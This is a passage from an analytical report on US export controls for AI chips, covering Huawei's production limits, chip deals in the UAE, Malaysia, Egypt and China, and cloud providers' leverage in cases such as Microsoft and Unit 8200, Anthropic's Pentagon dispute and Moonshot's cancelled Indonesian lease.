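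Huang's argument about China itself has more support. He says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to zero, and The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* attributes Huawei's large role there directly to US export controls. Epoch AI adds that the controls push Chinese developers to use Ascend chips, and that these developers find faults and help Huawei improve its software. More orders cannot increase the supply of memory this year, but they give Huawei the money and a reason to invest in more.

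It is less clear that selling to China would prevent this. If all 879,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved reached China, they would provide at least as much computing power as everything Huawei makes in 2026, reducing the shortage and possibly Huawei's prices. It is not known how many have arrived. Yet Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre* reports that Xu said in September that China had to aim for complete self-sufficiency because it could not let others decide whether it gets chips. This agrees with Kuiken's view, although Huawei has reason to promote a policy it gains from.

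Sales to China could also work against Sacks's aim of keeping Huawei out of other countries, because each American chip that meets demand in China may leave Huawei with one more to export. The November rule should have the opposite effect in the short term, because Chinese developers who can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia will want more Ascend chips at home. For now, the United States can therefore restrict Chinese users without leaving Huawei many chips to sell abroad. Restricting Malaysian or Brazilian buyers, however, increases demand for whatever Huawei does export.

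Both sides should treat the production estimates cautiously. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made four times as many, largely with foreign parts. Today's forecasts could also prove too low if Chinese chip makers find an unexpected source of memory.

The critics' argument would weaken once Huawei could satisfy Chinese customers and still export on a large scale. For example, exporting the equivalent of one million H100s a year would amount to about 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output and could equip more than a dozen projects the size of the 10,000-B300 example. That is more than Huawei's entire production in 2026, and about what Epoch AI expects it to make in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI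 calculates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, a tenth of which would be more than one million. Large-scale competition abroad is therefore unlikely before about 2030, unless Huawei finds much more foreign memory or Beijing gives exports priority over Chinese developers.

Earlier signs should appear in China. In November 2026, DeepSeek was limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read because it needed the computing power for training. If Chinese developers stop rationing their services and the price of Ascend chips starts to fall, Huawei will have more chips to offer foreign buyers.

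## Chip deals in the UAE, Malaysia, Egypt and China

Huawei cannot yet export many AI chips, but American officials may still ease their terms because they expect that to change. The Trump administration was divided over this in 2025. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, officials close to the technology industry tended to believe that China was ready to offer alternatives if Washington restricted exports, while officials more hostile to China were sceptical of the Gulf deals' size, speed and light safeguards.

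Events in the UAE, Malaysia, Egypt and China up to early December 2026 offer a rough test of these views. If competition explains a change in the American terms, the buyer should have had a Chinese offer big enough to matter, and other buyers with similar offers should have received similar treatment.

### The United Arab Emirates

The US already required a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to the UAE when President Trump visited in May 2025. The two governments announced a partnership that, according to press reports, would let the UAE buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies on a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

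The licences came slowly. On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and gave a similar approval to Humain, a Saudi company, according to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. That was about a third of what G42 had hoped for each year. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish the requirements, so outsiders cannot judge how burdensome they were. By July 2026, only a first batch of undisclosed size had reached G42, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

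BIS eased the terms on 10 July 2026, in a rule published four days later. The rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempts Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies, and certain American companies and their subsidiaries. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) pointed out that BIS still has to approve recipients by name, although press reports described the rule as making chips licence-free for the UAE.

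The two Emirati companies are G42 and Core42, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). The American ones are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Any other Emirati company, even a state-owned one, must get a licence or ask BIS to add it to the list. BIS expects the whole rule to save only about 50 licence applications a year, but the exempted companies are the ones planning very large data centres.

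The Commerce Department had attached security and reporting duties to licences that G42 no longer needed, so those duties did not apply to its new purchases. BIS replaced them with a condition on ownership, which gives G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027 (270 days) to become American companies. If they miss the deadline, they must apply to stay on the list, and BIS will review their compliance record. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which would give the US government more oversight.

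Just Security warned that the July rule also removed limits on Chinese companies' remote access to Emirati data centres, since the United States had imposed those limits through licences. But the rule still requires approved companies to obey US controls on how chips are used and who uses them. In November, BIS expanded those controls to include its new limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies. G42 should now need a licence to serve such customers above the threshold, despite its approved status. The gap Just Security identified therefore seems to have lasted about four months.

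The UAE licence requirement in the November rule is probably the July arrangement in a different legal form, although Holland & Knight describe it as new. In July, BIS kept the UAE under a worldwide licence requirement that it was enforcing only for some countries. The November rule abolished the worldwide requirement, so BIS needed a separate one for the UAE. BIS retained the exception for approved companies, so G42 kept what it had gained in July.

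### Why the UAE got easier terms

The war with Iran fits the timing well. In the July rule, BIS praised the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also linked the change to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. The same rule eased exports of military equipment, satellites and spacecraft, which a shortage or surplus of Huawei chips could not explain. The change is more like the Cold War cases in which donors tolerated broken conditions because they needed an ally.

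The war also made Emirati data centres a worse investment. Iranian drones and missiles struck data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down when Just Security published its analysis in July. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security then assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the investment. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

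In the bargaining formula, this lowers A, the value of American chips to the operator. If A falls from 100 to 70 and no rival has a usable offer, the largest burden the operator will accept also falls from 100 to 70. A supplier that had imposed a burden of 80 would have to reduce it or lose the sale. American officials could therefore have had a commercial reason to ease their terms even without competition from Huawei.

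The UAE also offered investment. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the November 2025 sales only after pressing the UAE to carry out its investment pledges. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) reports that approvals for chips under the July rule also depended on a renewed Emirati commitment to match them with investment in American AI infrastructure. BIS valued existing Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion.

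Just Security found no new security commitments from the UAE and no concession on its relations with China or Russia. The United States may still have had leverage but used it to get investment and American ownership of G42 instead, much as it seems to have sought commercial and diplomatic gains from its nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia.

Financial ties between the two countries' leading families may be another cause. Before the November 2025 approvals, the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Just Security suggests that these ties may have helped the UAE get the July rule. But the fact that the purchase came first does not show that it influenced either decision, and the war and the investment pledges could explain both without it.

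Huawei could not have supplied what G42 wanted. The November 2025 approval covered GB300 systems, which use B300 processors. Matching 35,000 B300s at 4-bit arithmetic would take about 236,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, more than a fifth of the number that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. Matching the 100,000 Nvidia chips a year that G42 had sought would take nearly two thirds of that number. Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* that Huawei had approached buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia in 2025 with only a couple of thousand chips, which were not its best.

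Some American officials may still have worried about what Huawei could supply later. G42's reported ties to Huawei made a turn to China more believable, but they also made other officials reluctant to send G42 American chips. According to Just Security, these ties may have been one reason for the State Department's caution. A buyer that stays close to a rival can therefore face stricter conditions, because the supplier worries that its technology will leak.

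Saudi Arabia could approach Huawei as easily as the UAE could, but the July rule gave Humain no exemption like G42's. If fear of Huawei had been the main reason for the rule, Saudi Arabia would probably have received a similar exemption. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two countries differ in other ways and Humain had fewer concrete plans for its chips. Together with Huawei's small output, though, it suggests that competition played a minor part.

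### Malaysia

Until November 2026, most companies in Malaysia did not need a US licence to buy advanced chips, because BIS enforced the requirement only for certain groups of countries and for companies headquartered in places such as China. The main American condition on the Malaysian government was less formal. BIS had warned in 2025 that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking US export rules.

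In September 2026, Malaysia was leaning towards buying Huawei's Ascend chips despite the American warning, for a government project worth 2 billion ringgit, or $494 million (The Business Times, *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*). The project is meant to give the country more control over national data. Malaysia was considering the older 910C because Huawei was still making the Ascend 950 in limited numbers. American officials had named the 910C in their warning, and their legal argument is easiest to make for that chip. The newspaper's sources did not know how many chips the government would buy.

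The Business Times reported only that Malaysia was evaluating Huawei's chips. If Malaysia did choose them, it would be the first government outside China known to have officially picked Chinese AI chips over American ones. An earlier plan is a reason for caution. Malaysia announced a project with 3,000 Huawei AI chips in May 2025, but according to Stan, no one had confirmed any exports of Huawei's Ascend chips to any country by late August 2026. Reports of what Malaysian ministers said about American chips in November 2026 do not mention the Huawei project, so they don't show whether the government went ahead with it.

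Malaysia may also have had motives other than avoiding American conditions. A government that wants control over its data may prefer not to depend on American companies even if they attach no conditions. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said that Malaysia doesn't want to be only a consumer of foreign technology, although Huawei's chips would be foreign too. One person familiar with the discussions told The Business Times that the government saw the choice as purely commercial.

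Two months later, the November rule extended the US licence requirement for advanced chips to Malaysia. Washington was probably more concerned about smuggling and about Chinese companies renting chips there than about losing Malaysia to Huawei, which would have been a reason not to add a burden at that time. Morrison Foerster also mentions worldwide attention to the diversion of chips to China and predictions that Congress would scrutinise the administration's policy.

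The tougher approach may reflect who wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The bargaining models treat the supplier as a single player, but different parts of a government can want different things from the same buyer.

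Malaysian ministers responded by promising to cooperate. "We will comply", the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November, in an interview covered by The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, went further, telling data-centre operators that they should not operate in Malaysia if unwilling to follow American rules, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. His ministry planned to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements once Washington had explained them.

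Johari's warning could give the American conditions more force. An operator that breaks them might lose access to future Nvidia chips and also no longer be welcome in Malaysia, and buying from Huawei would not solve the second problem. It isn't clear whether he meant the warning to apply to an operator that uses no American chips, since much of his statement concerned companies that want to buy them.

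Malaysia had good reason to cooperate. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved data-centre and cloud investments worth 123.5 billion ringgit, about 62 times the budget of the government project for which it was considering Huawei. Huawei might be able to equip that project, but not all those data centres. Amir said Malaysia's large operators were mostly Western and mainly used their capacity themselves. Operators with American parent companies are exempt from the licence requirement, so it places only a light burden on much of the industry.

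CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the rule could cut the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That was its worst case, in which data centres are disrupted for six months and operators postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. The Malaysian economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. But a local operator with many Chinese customers could lose most of its business.

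A minister's promise is weak evidence that operators will comply, and Malaysia's record on smuggling shows how hard compliance may be to check. The United States blacklisted three companies it described as Malaysian, though Malaysia says only two of them are. The Malaysian government promised to tell data centres not to host or serve the blacklisted firms. But Johari said he had seen no documents showing that tenants had traded or re-exported chips, and he wanted to examine the shipping papers that the companies themselves had submitted. A smuggler is unlikely to have declared its chips honestly, so those papers alone may not reveal much.

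Malaysia also wants the United States to do more of the checking. Johari said Washington should investigate buyers and tell Malaysia which companies planned to bring in chips. Under the November rule, BIS passes much of that work to exporters and data centres. If each government expects the other to find the offenders, the chance of detection stays low and operators have little reason to comply.

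The November rule makes American chips harder to buy, which strengthens the case for the Malaysian government's Huawei project. But it also gives Malaysia more to lose by annoying Washington, because BIS considers a government's cooperation when it reviews licence applications for companies in that country. Private operators might lose many licences because of a single Huawei data centre that spared the government some paperwork.

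### Egypt

US rules require a licence for advanced chips going to Egypt, as they did for the UAE. Huawei offered the Egyptian government a way to avoid that requirement. According to Stan, Huawei's bid in a government tender included 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for training AI models and another 600 chips, either the same type or older 910Bs, for running finished models in two further clusters. Huawei promised to build everything within 12 months.

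The order's 2,008 chips would match only about 300 Nvidia B300s at 4-bit arithmetic, even if all of them were Ascend 950s. But Huawei is a more believable rival for a small order. This one would take less than 0.2% of its expected 2026 production, so Huawei could deliver it despite the shortage in China. Huawei would also gain a foreign customer to show other governments. Egypt therefore had a stronger Chinese alternative for its project than the UAE had for its much larger one.

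In late August, the US State Department was trying to assemble a competing bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo. Xi and Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, agreed to "expand cooperation" on AI but signed no concrete agreements, according to Arab News. On 3 September, the day after Xi left, Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, met a group of American data-centre developers, which state media did not name.

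On 9 September, Hindi announced a data centre that will use Nvidia technology. Its builders are Vodafone Business, the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric and Cassava Technologies, which is Nvidia's main partner in Africa. They plan a first phase of 20 megawatts, costing $200 million over three years, and eventually 200 megawatts for $1 billion. If the whole first-phase budget went on chips, it would buy 5,000 B300s at the $40,000 each that Epoch AI assumes. That would still be far more computing power than Huawei offered.

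This announcement appears to concern a different project from the tender. Huawei had bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government, whereas a partnership of companies will build the Nvidia-based one. The partners are not the three companies that the State Department was trying to bring together, although both plans involve Nvidia technology. In its report on the announcement, Arab News does not say that anyone had won the government tender. Egypt could buy Huawei's chips for its own data centres and still welcome a private one that runs on Nvidia's.

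There is also no sign in these reports that the United States eased its licence terms for Egypt. It seems to have improved its offer instead, as the World Bank may have done when it faced Chinese competition. In the earlier example, the buyer would accept conditions that reduced the value of the American offer by up to 40. If diplomats raised that value from 100 to 120 by arranging finance or bringing in partners, the limit would rise to 60.

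The November rule kept the licence requirement for Egypt's group of countries, so the published terms for Egypt are no easier than before. The United States could still have privately promised a quick review or accepted weaker security checks. Such a change would appear in a licence, which is normally confidential, and not in the regulations.

Other explanations for the Nvidia-based project are plausible. The partners may have been planning it long before Huawei made its bid, since companies rarely arrange a $1 billion data centre in two weeks. Hindi may have timed the announcement to follow Xi's visit so that Egypt would look open to both sides. Egypt also wants to become a regional centre for data processing, which would require many more chips than Huawei offered. The country has been short of energy for years, and this may limit it more than export conditions do.

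### China

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In 2023, it tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through foreign affiliates. Many Chinese companies then rented computing power abroad. In December 2025, the United States began to allow more direct sales. By the end of May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved exports of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies, subject to conditions such as customer checks and a limit on total shipments.

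Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips during those six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), so the department approved about a quarter. Tencent received approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the car maker BYD for 4,000, which together make up less than a third of the approved chips. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies that it says have links to the Chinese military.

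The applications suggest that Chinese companies still badly wanted American chips, even with conditions. The requested chips would provide nearly four times as much computing power as Huawei is expected to produce in 2026, if they perform on average about as well as Nvidia's H100. Some applicants may have asked for more than they needed because they expected only partial approval. Companies that applied before January 2026 had not necessarily agreed to the conditions for the H200, because BIS had not yet published them.

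Korea JoongAng Daily reports that it remains unclear how many of the approved chips reached China. If few did, Chinese companies might have rejected the conditions, Beijing might have told them to buy domestic chips, or Nvidia might have found better uses for its limited factory capacity. The licence figures alone cannot show whether buyers accepted the conditions, let alone complied with them.

Fear of competition may have influenced the decision to sell. Lutnick argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which implies that stricter terms would help Chinese rivals. But Nvidia and AMD also wanted the revenue, and would have asked for easier terms even if Huawei had made no AI chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who opposes such sales, questioned whether the department had done a serious security review before it approved them.

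In November 2026, the United States imposed further restrictions on Chinese companies, limiting their access to chips in foreign data centres and to foreign factories that make chips the companies design themselves. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, warned that the restrictions could slow the next generation of AI models in the short term.

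Several Chinese companies also said they would use more domestic chips. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that executives from Tencent and Alibaba told investors Chinese developers would increasingly need domestic chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training its next Qwen models on chips it had designed. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the new rules "a huge boost" that had made everyone more determined to switch.

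These statements deserve some caution, because Alibaba gains if investors and customers believe in its chips, and few Chinese executives would want to sound reluctant to use domestic technology. Chen himself described the short-term effect as a "total lockdown". The pressure also falls mainly on companies that train large models. Jia Zijian, who runs an education technology company, said businesses building applications had hardly noticed the rules, because very few of them train models and those that do have little need for the fastest chips.

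Still, the Chinese case shows how cutting off supply can create a lasting rival. In the earlier example with reliable delivery, the rival's offer was worth 34 after a switching cost of 20, so the buyer would accept American conditions costing up to 66. Now suppose the United States cuts the buyer off for two years and the buyer switches. When American chips become available again, the buyer has already spent the 20, so the rival's offer is worth 54. The buyer will then accept conditions costing up to only 46, even if the rival's chips have not improved.

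Orders from cut-off customers will probably have helped the rival improve its chips. Zhang Yi, the founder of the research firm iiMedia, predicted that the move to domestic technology would become "irreversible" once Chinese hardware and software worked well together. This is plausible because a company that has adapted its software to Huawei's chips would have to pay again to switch back if it had stopped maintaining its Nvidia version.

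American controls are only one reason China has its own chip industry. China's government had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022, and it might have steered companies towards domestic suppliers even without the controls. The controls slow Chinese chipmakers, and the United States has so far kept much computing power out of Chinese hands. But because the controls also encourage the domestic industry, a later offer to sell chips on conditions will probably have less influence over Chinese buyers than it would have had in 2022.

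### What the four cases can prove

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Buyer | American condition | Alternative | Outcome | Explanations other than competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE (G42) | Licence with security and reporting duties | Huawei, but with far too few chips | Duties removed for new purchases; G42 must become American or reapply | War, investment pledges, reported financial ties |
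| Malaysia | Warning against Ascend chips, then licences from November 2026 | Huawei 910Cs for one government project | Stricter American terms; ministers promised to comply; no Huawei purchase confirmed | Smuggling, pressure from Congress, Malaysia's wish to control its data |
| Egypt | Licence | Huawei's bid with 2,008 chips | American counter-offer; no known easing of terms or winner of the tender | Diplomacy, companies' existing plans |
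| China | Licence with customer checks and a limit on shipments | Huawei and other domestic makers | 879,000 chips approved, then tighter limits on remote access; more use of domestic chips | Chip makers' wish for revenue, pressure from Congress, Beijing's industrial policy |

The largest concession went to the UAE, which had no Chinese offer of the size it needed. Egypt, which had an offer that Huawei could probably have delivered, got a better American proposal but no known relief from the conditions. If fear of Huawei had been the main influence on American terms, Egypt would probably have received the larger concession.

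But four cases are far too few to rule that influence out. They are also not independent, because the same government set the conditions each time, the main rival was always Huawei, and a single rule in November changed the terms for several buyers at once. These cases drew attention because the sums were large or the politics were tense. Smaller buyers may have won easier licences by mentioning Huawei without the public knowing. The licensing records for China came out only because the chairman of a congressional committee used his legal power to release them.

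The deadline for data centres that already served many Chinese customers falls in February 2027, and G42 has until April to become an American company. If BIS lets either deadline pass without consequences, buyers elsewhere will have more reason to doubt its threats, whether or not Huawei has chips to sell them.

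## Cloud services

The buyers in Malaysia, Egypt and the UAE mostly wanted to install their own chips. A cloud customer rents computing power instead. The provider can cut off a customer at any time, but the customer can leave without writing off any servers.

In the earlier example, a renter one year into a four-year arrangement had 75 to lose from a cut-off, while an owner had only 20. If another provider will take the renter on the next day at the same price, the renter's loss falls to almost nothing. A cloud provider's leverage therefore depends on how much the customer would lose by switching.

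### What it costs to change provider

Moving data costs most AI developers very little. The large American providers have charged around five cents a gigabyte to transfer large volumes out of their clouds. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, so transferring it out would cost about $50 and take under two minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. In 2024, Amazon, Google and Microsoft said they would waive the charge for customers who leave altogether.

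Software can be a bigger obstacle. A company that has built its applications on one provider's databases and security tools may need months to rewrite them. The UK's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider each year, though some of those who stayed were presumably satisfied. A developer that rents Nvidia chips and little else has less to rewrite, because its CUDA programs will run on the same chips in any data centre. If it switches to renting Huawei chips, it has to do all the work of moving its software off CUDA.

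For large AI customers, finding available chips is probably the main difficulty. Liquid Compute, a New York startup that tracks more than 200 data-centre companies, put the price of renting one Nvidia B300 at $4.55 an hour in November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. A customer that had rented 8,000 B300s at the earlier price and then lost its contract would have paid $222 million a year more to replace them at the later price, if it could find 8,000 in one place.

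Long contracts also bind customers, sometimes more tightly than they bind the provider. Datasection, a Japanese company, has reportedly reserved most of its first 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips for Tencent for three years, and Tencent is also expected to be the main user of a Sydney data centre under a five-year contract. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* adds that Datasection may end the agreements if US rules change. The company expected to find new customers easily and to stop work for about a week at worst.

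### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's European data centres. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft says it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence that supported parts of the report. He said Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry but would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel.

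By then, much of the data had apparently gone. The Guardian's intelligence sources said that the unit had moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of a Dutch data centre within days of the August article, and that it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper, so those sources are the only basis for the claim about the destination. An Israeli security official said the cut-off had not harmed the army's operations. He had reason to say so whether or not it was true, but the move may not have been difficult. A connection of 100 gigabits a second can carry 8,000 terabytes in just over a week, and the transfer would cost $400,000 at five cents a gigabyte.

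Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military and reported in May that it had found no breach of its terms. Smith said the second review used Microsoft's own business records and did not look at the customer's files. A provider that keeps its customers' data private may take years to discover a breach, so the chance of detection and cut-off, d in the formula for compliance, can be low even though the provider can disable an account in seconds.

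The formula for threats implies that a supplier has little reason to cut off a customer if a rival can replace the whole service. Microsoft did it anyway. It may have wanted no part in the surveillance, or it may have been responding to protests by employees and to the legal risk of holding such data in Europe. If g is the value a supplier places on not being involved, then it will carry out the threat when

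(1 − k)h + g > m

Even if a rival can replace everything (k = 1), the supplier will act as long as g exceeds the lost business, m. Its threat is then believable but prevents no harm.

A customer can also negotiate a contract that bars the supplier from cutting it off. In October 2025, The Guardian and its partners reported that Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon, known as Project Nimbus, forbids the two companies from suspending service even if Israel breaks their usual terms. Google has said that the government ministries using the contract agree to follow its terms of service. If The Guardian's report is right, Amazon would have had less power over Unit 8200's data than Microsoft did.

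### Anthropic, OpenAI and the US Defense Department

In early 2026, the Defense Department and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a dispute over the supply of models rather than computing power, but the customer again had alternatives. Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million, refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said it had no interest in either forbidden use, but that a company should not dictate military decisions.

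Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble detailed profiles from data the government can buy. He also said current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, after the company rejected the department's final terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep its products out of military contractors' work for the department.

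OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same night. It said the contract allowed all lawful uses but ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI would run the models on its own cloud servers and keep its technical safeguards. Critics objected that the limits relied heavily on existing law, which Anthropic had considered inadequate. Within days, OpenAI added more explicit wording against surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had rushed the deal.

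OpenAI was therefore only partly a rival supplier in this report's sense. If its account is right, it kept similar limits but gave the department more say in interpreting them, whereas if the critics are right, it offered weaker limits. Either way, Anthropic could refuse to supply its own models but not control how the department used other companies' models. Switching still took time, since Trump allowed six months to phase out Claude.

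Few customers can punish a supplier the way a government can. If contractors had to drop Claude too, Anthropic stood to lose much more than one contract, which raises m. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order and the designation. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

Unit 8200 and the Defense Department could each turn to a competitor under the same country's laws, because only one company had imposed each condition. When a government imposes a condition on every provider in its jurisdiction, a customer has to leave the jurisdiction to avoid it. For advanced computing power, the customer also has to give up American chips, because US rules apply to them even in Osaka and Sydney.

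### Nvidia's cap on Chinese business

Chinese companies relied more on foreign data centres after April 2025, when the United States tightened controls on sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia in data centres leased from non-Chinese operators. Hutong Research, cited in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, estimated that foreign data centres supplied about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies by late 2026.

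It is hard to tell how much of Southeast Asia's capacity these customers used. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* cites industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts served the Chinese market, but Malaysian rules do not require data centres to disclose their users. Some of this capacity does not run AI chips. A person familiar with DayOne, a Singapore-based operator, says in The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) that TikTok uses its share of the company's data centres for ordinary processors.

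In the summer of 2026, Nvidia reportedly set its own limit on cloud providers' Chinese business. The Financial Times reported that at least 51% of a provider's services had to go to non-Chinese customers. Nvidia gave the instruction verbally and applied it worldwide, but only to new contracts, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. When asked, Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. Reports differ on whether the limit applies to services, revenue or the number of chips.

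Suppose a provider rents out 10,000 chips, 9,000 of them to Chinese companies. To meet the cap, it would have to find other customers for 4,100 chips as its leases came up for renewal. One Singapore-based provider told the Financial Times that it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States. Nvidia risked little because it had other buyers for its chips. The cap may also have been a legal precaution, since BIS's older licence requirement for remote access also applies above 50%.

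The cap was one company's condition, so a provider could in principle have bought AMD's chips instead. A Chinese customer could also have moved to a provider with more non-Chinese business. According to Tom's Hardware, Tencent has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia. If the cap covers a provider's whole business, Oracle could serve Tencent and stay far below 49%, while a small company with mostly Chinese customers could not. The cap might then have moved Chinese demand from small providers to large ones without reducing it much.

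The November rule closed both gaps, because it applies to AMD's chips too and, according to WilmerHale, has no exception for data centres that American companies run. BIS claims that the main restriction, a ban on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through third countries, has applied since 2023, although National Law Review expects this to surprise many companies in the region.

### Moonshot's cancelled lease

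Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, looked for chips in several countries. In July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused it of using advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand. Moonshot then held talks with European providers, in some cases about clusters of 8,000 or more chips, according to a CNBC report summarised in Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026). None of CNBC's sources said the talks led to a deal. One said the proposed terms would have required Moonshot to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, because providers and their lenders wanted protection against a future ban.

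Moonshot signed a $150 million contract to rent B300s in Indonesia. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) says it agreed to pay about half upfront (about $75 million), compared with a typical 15% ($22.5 million). Such a payment strengthens the provider's position, because a customer that leaves early may not get its money back. Moonshot probably had no good alternative, since it accepted those terms.

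The Information, a technology news site, reported on 19 November that Moonshot had cancelled the lease, citing two people with direct knowledge of the deal. Moonshot has not publicly confirmed the cancellation, according to Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* (2026). The November rule is a likely cause. BIS released it three days before the report, and the service was not due to start until 2027, so cancelling would not have interrupted Moonshot's work.

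The lease was also probably large enough to fall under the licence requirement. At late October prices, $150 million would rent about 2,200 B300s for one year or 740 for three. About 220 are enough to reach the rule's threshold, if their speed is measured on 4-bit numbers.

Private companies went further than the rule required. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's manufacturing partners told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that their servers would not ship. It also reports that some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for a project meant to serve ByteDance. According to Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, chip sellers also told cloud providers they could keep buying only if they had no Chinese customers, however small.

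Sellers may have been so strict because BIS can presume that they knew of a forbidden use, and because they could sell the chips elsewhere. Their caution also closes a possible loophole. The rule adds up capacity only within one data centre or a linked group, so a company like Moonshot might otherwise have rented small blocks of chips in many separate places. Those chips would be of little use for training a large model, but they could be used to answer users' questions, which was Moonshot's main interest in Europe, according to two of CNBC's sources.

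A customer evicted from a data centre may still keep its chips. Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reports that DayOne is ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, within 90 days because the United States blacklisted it. Malaysia's trade ministry says Speedmatrix rents space and electricity for servers that it imports itself (in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026)). Unlike Moonshot, which never had any chips to move, Speedmatrix can move its servers if it finds another landlord.

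### Where the demand went

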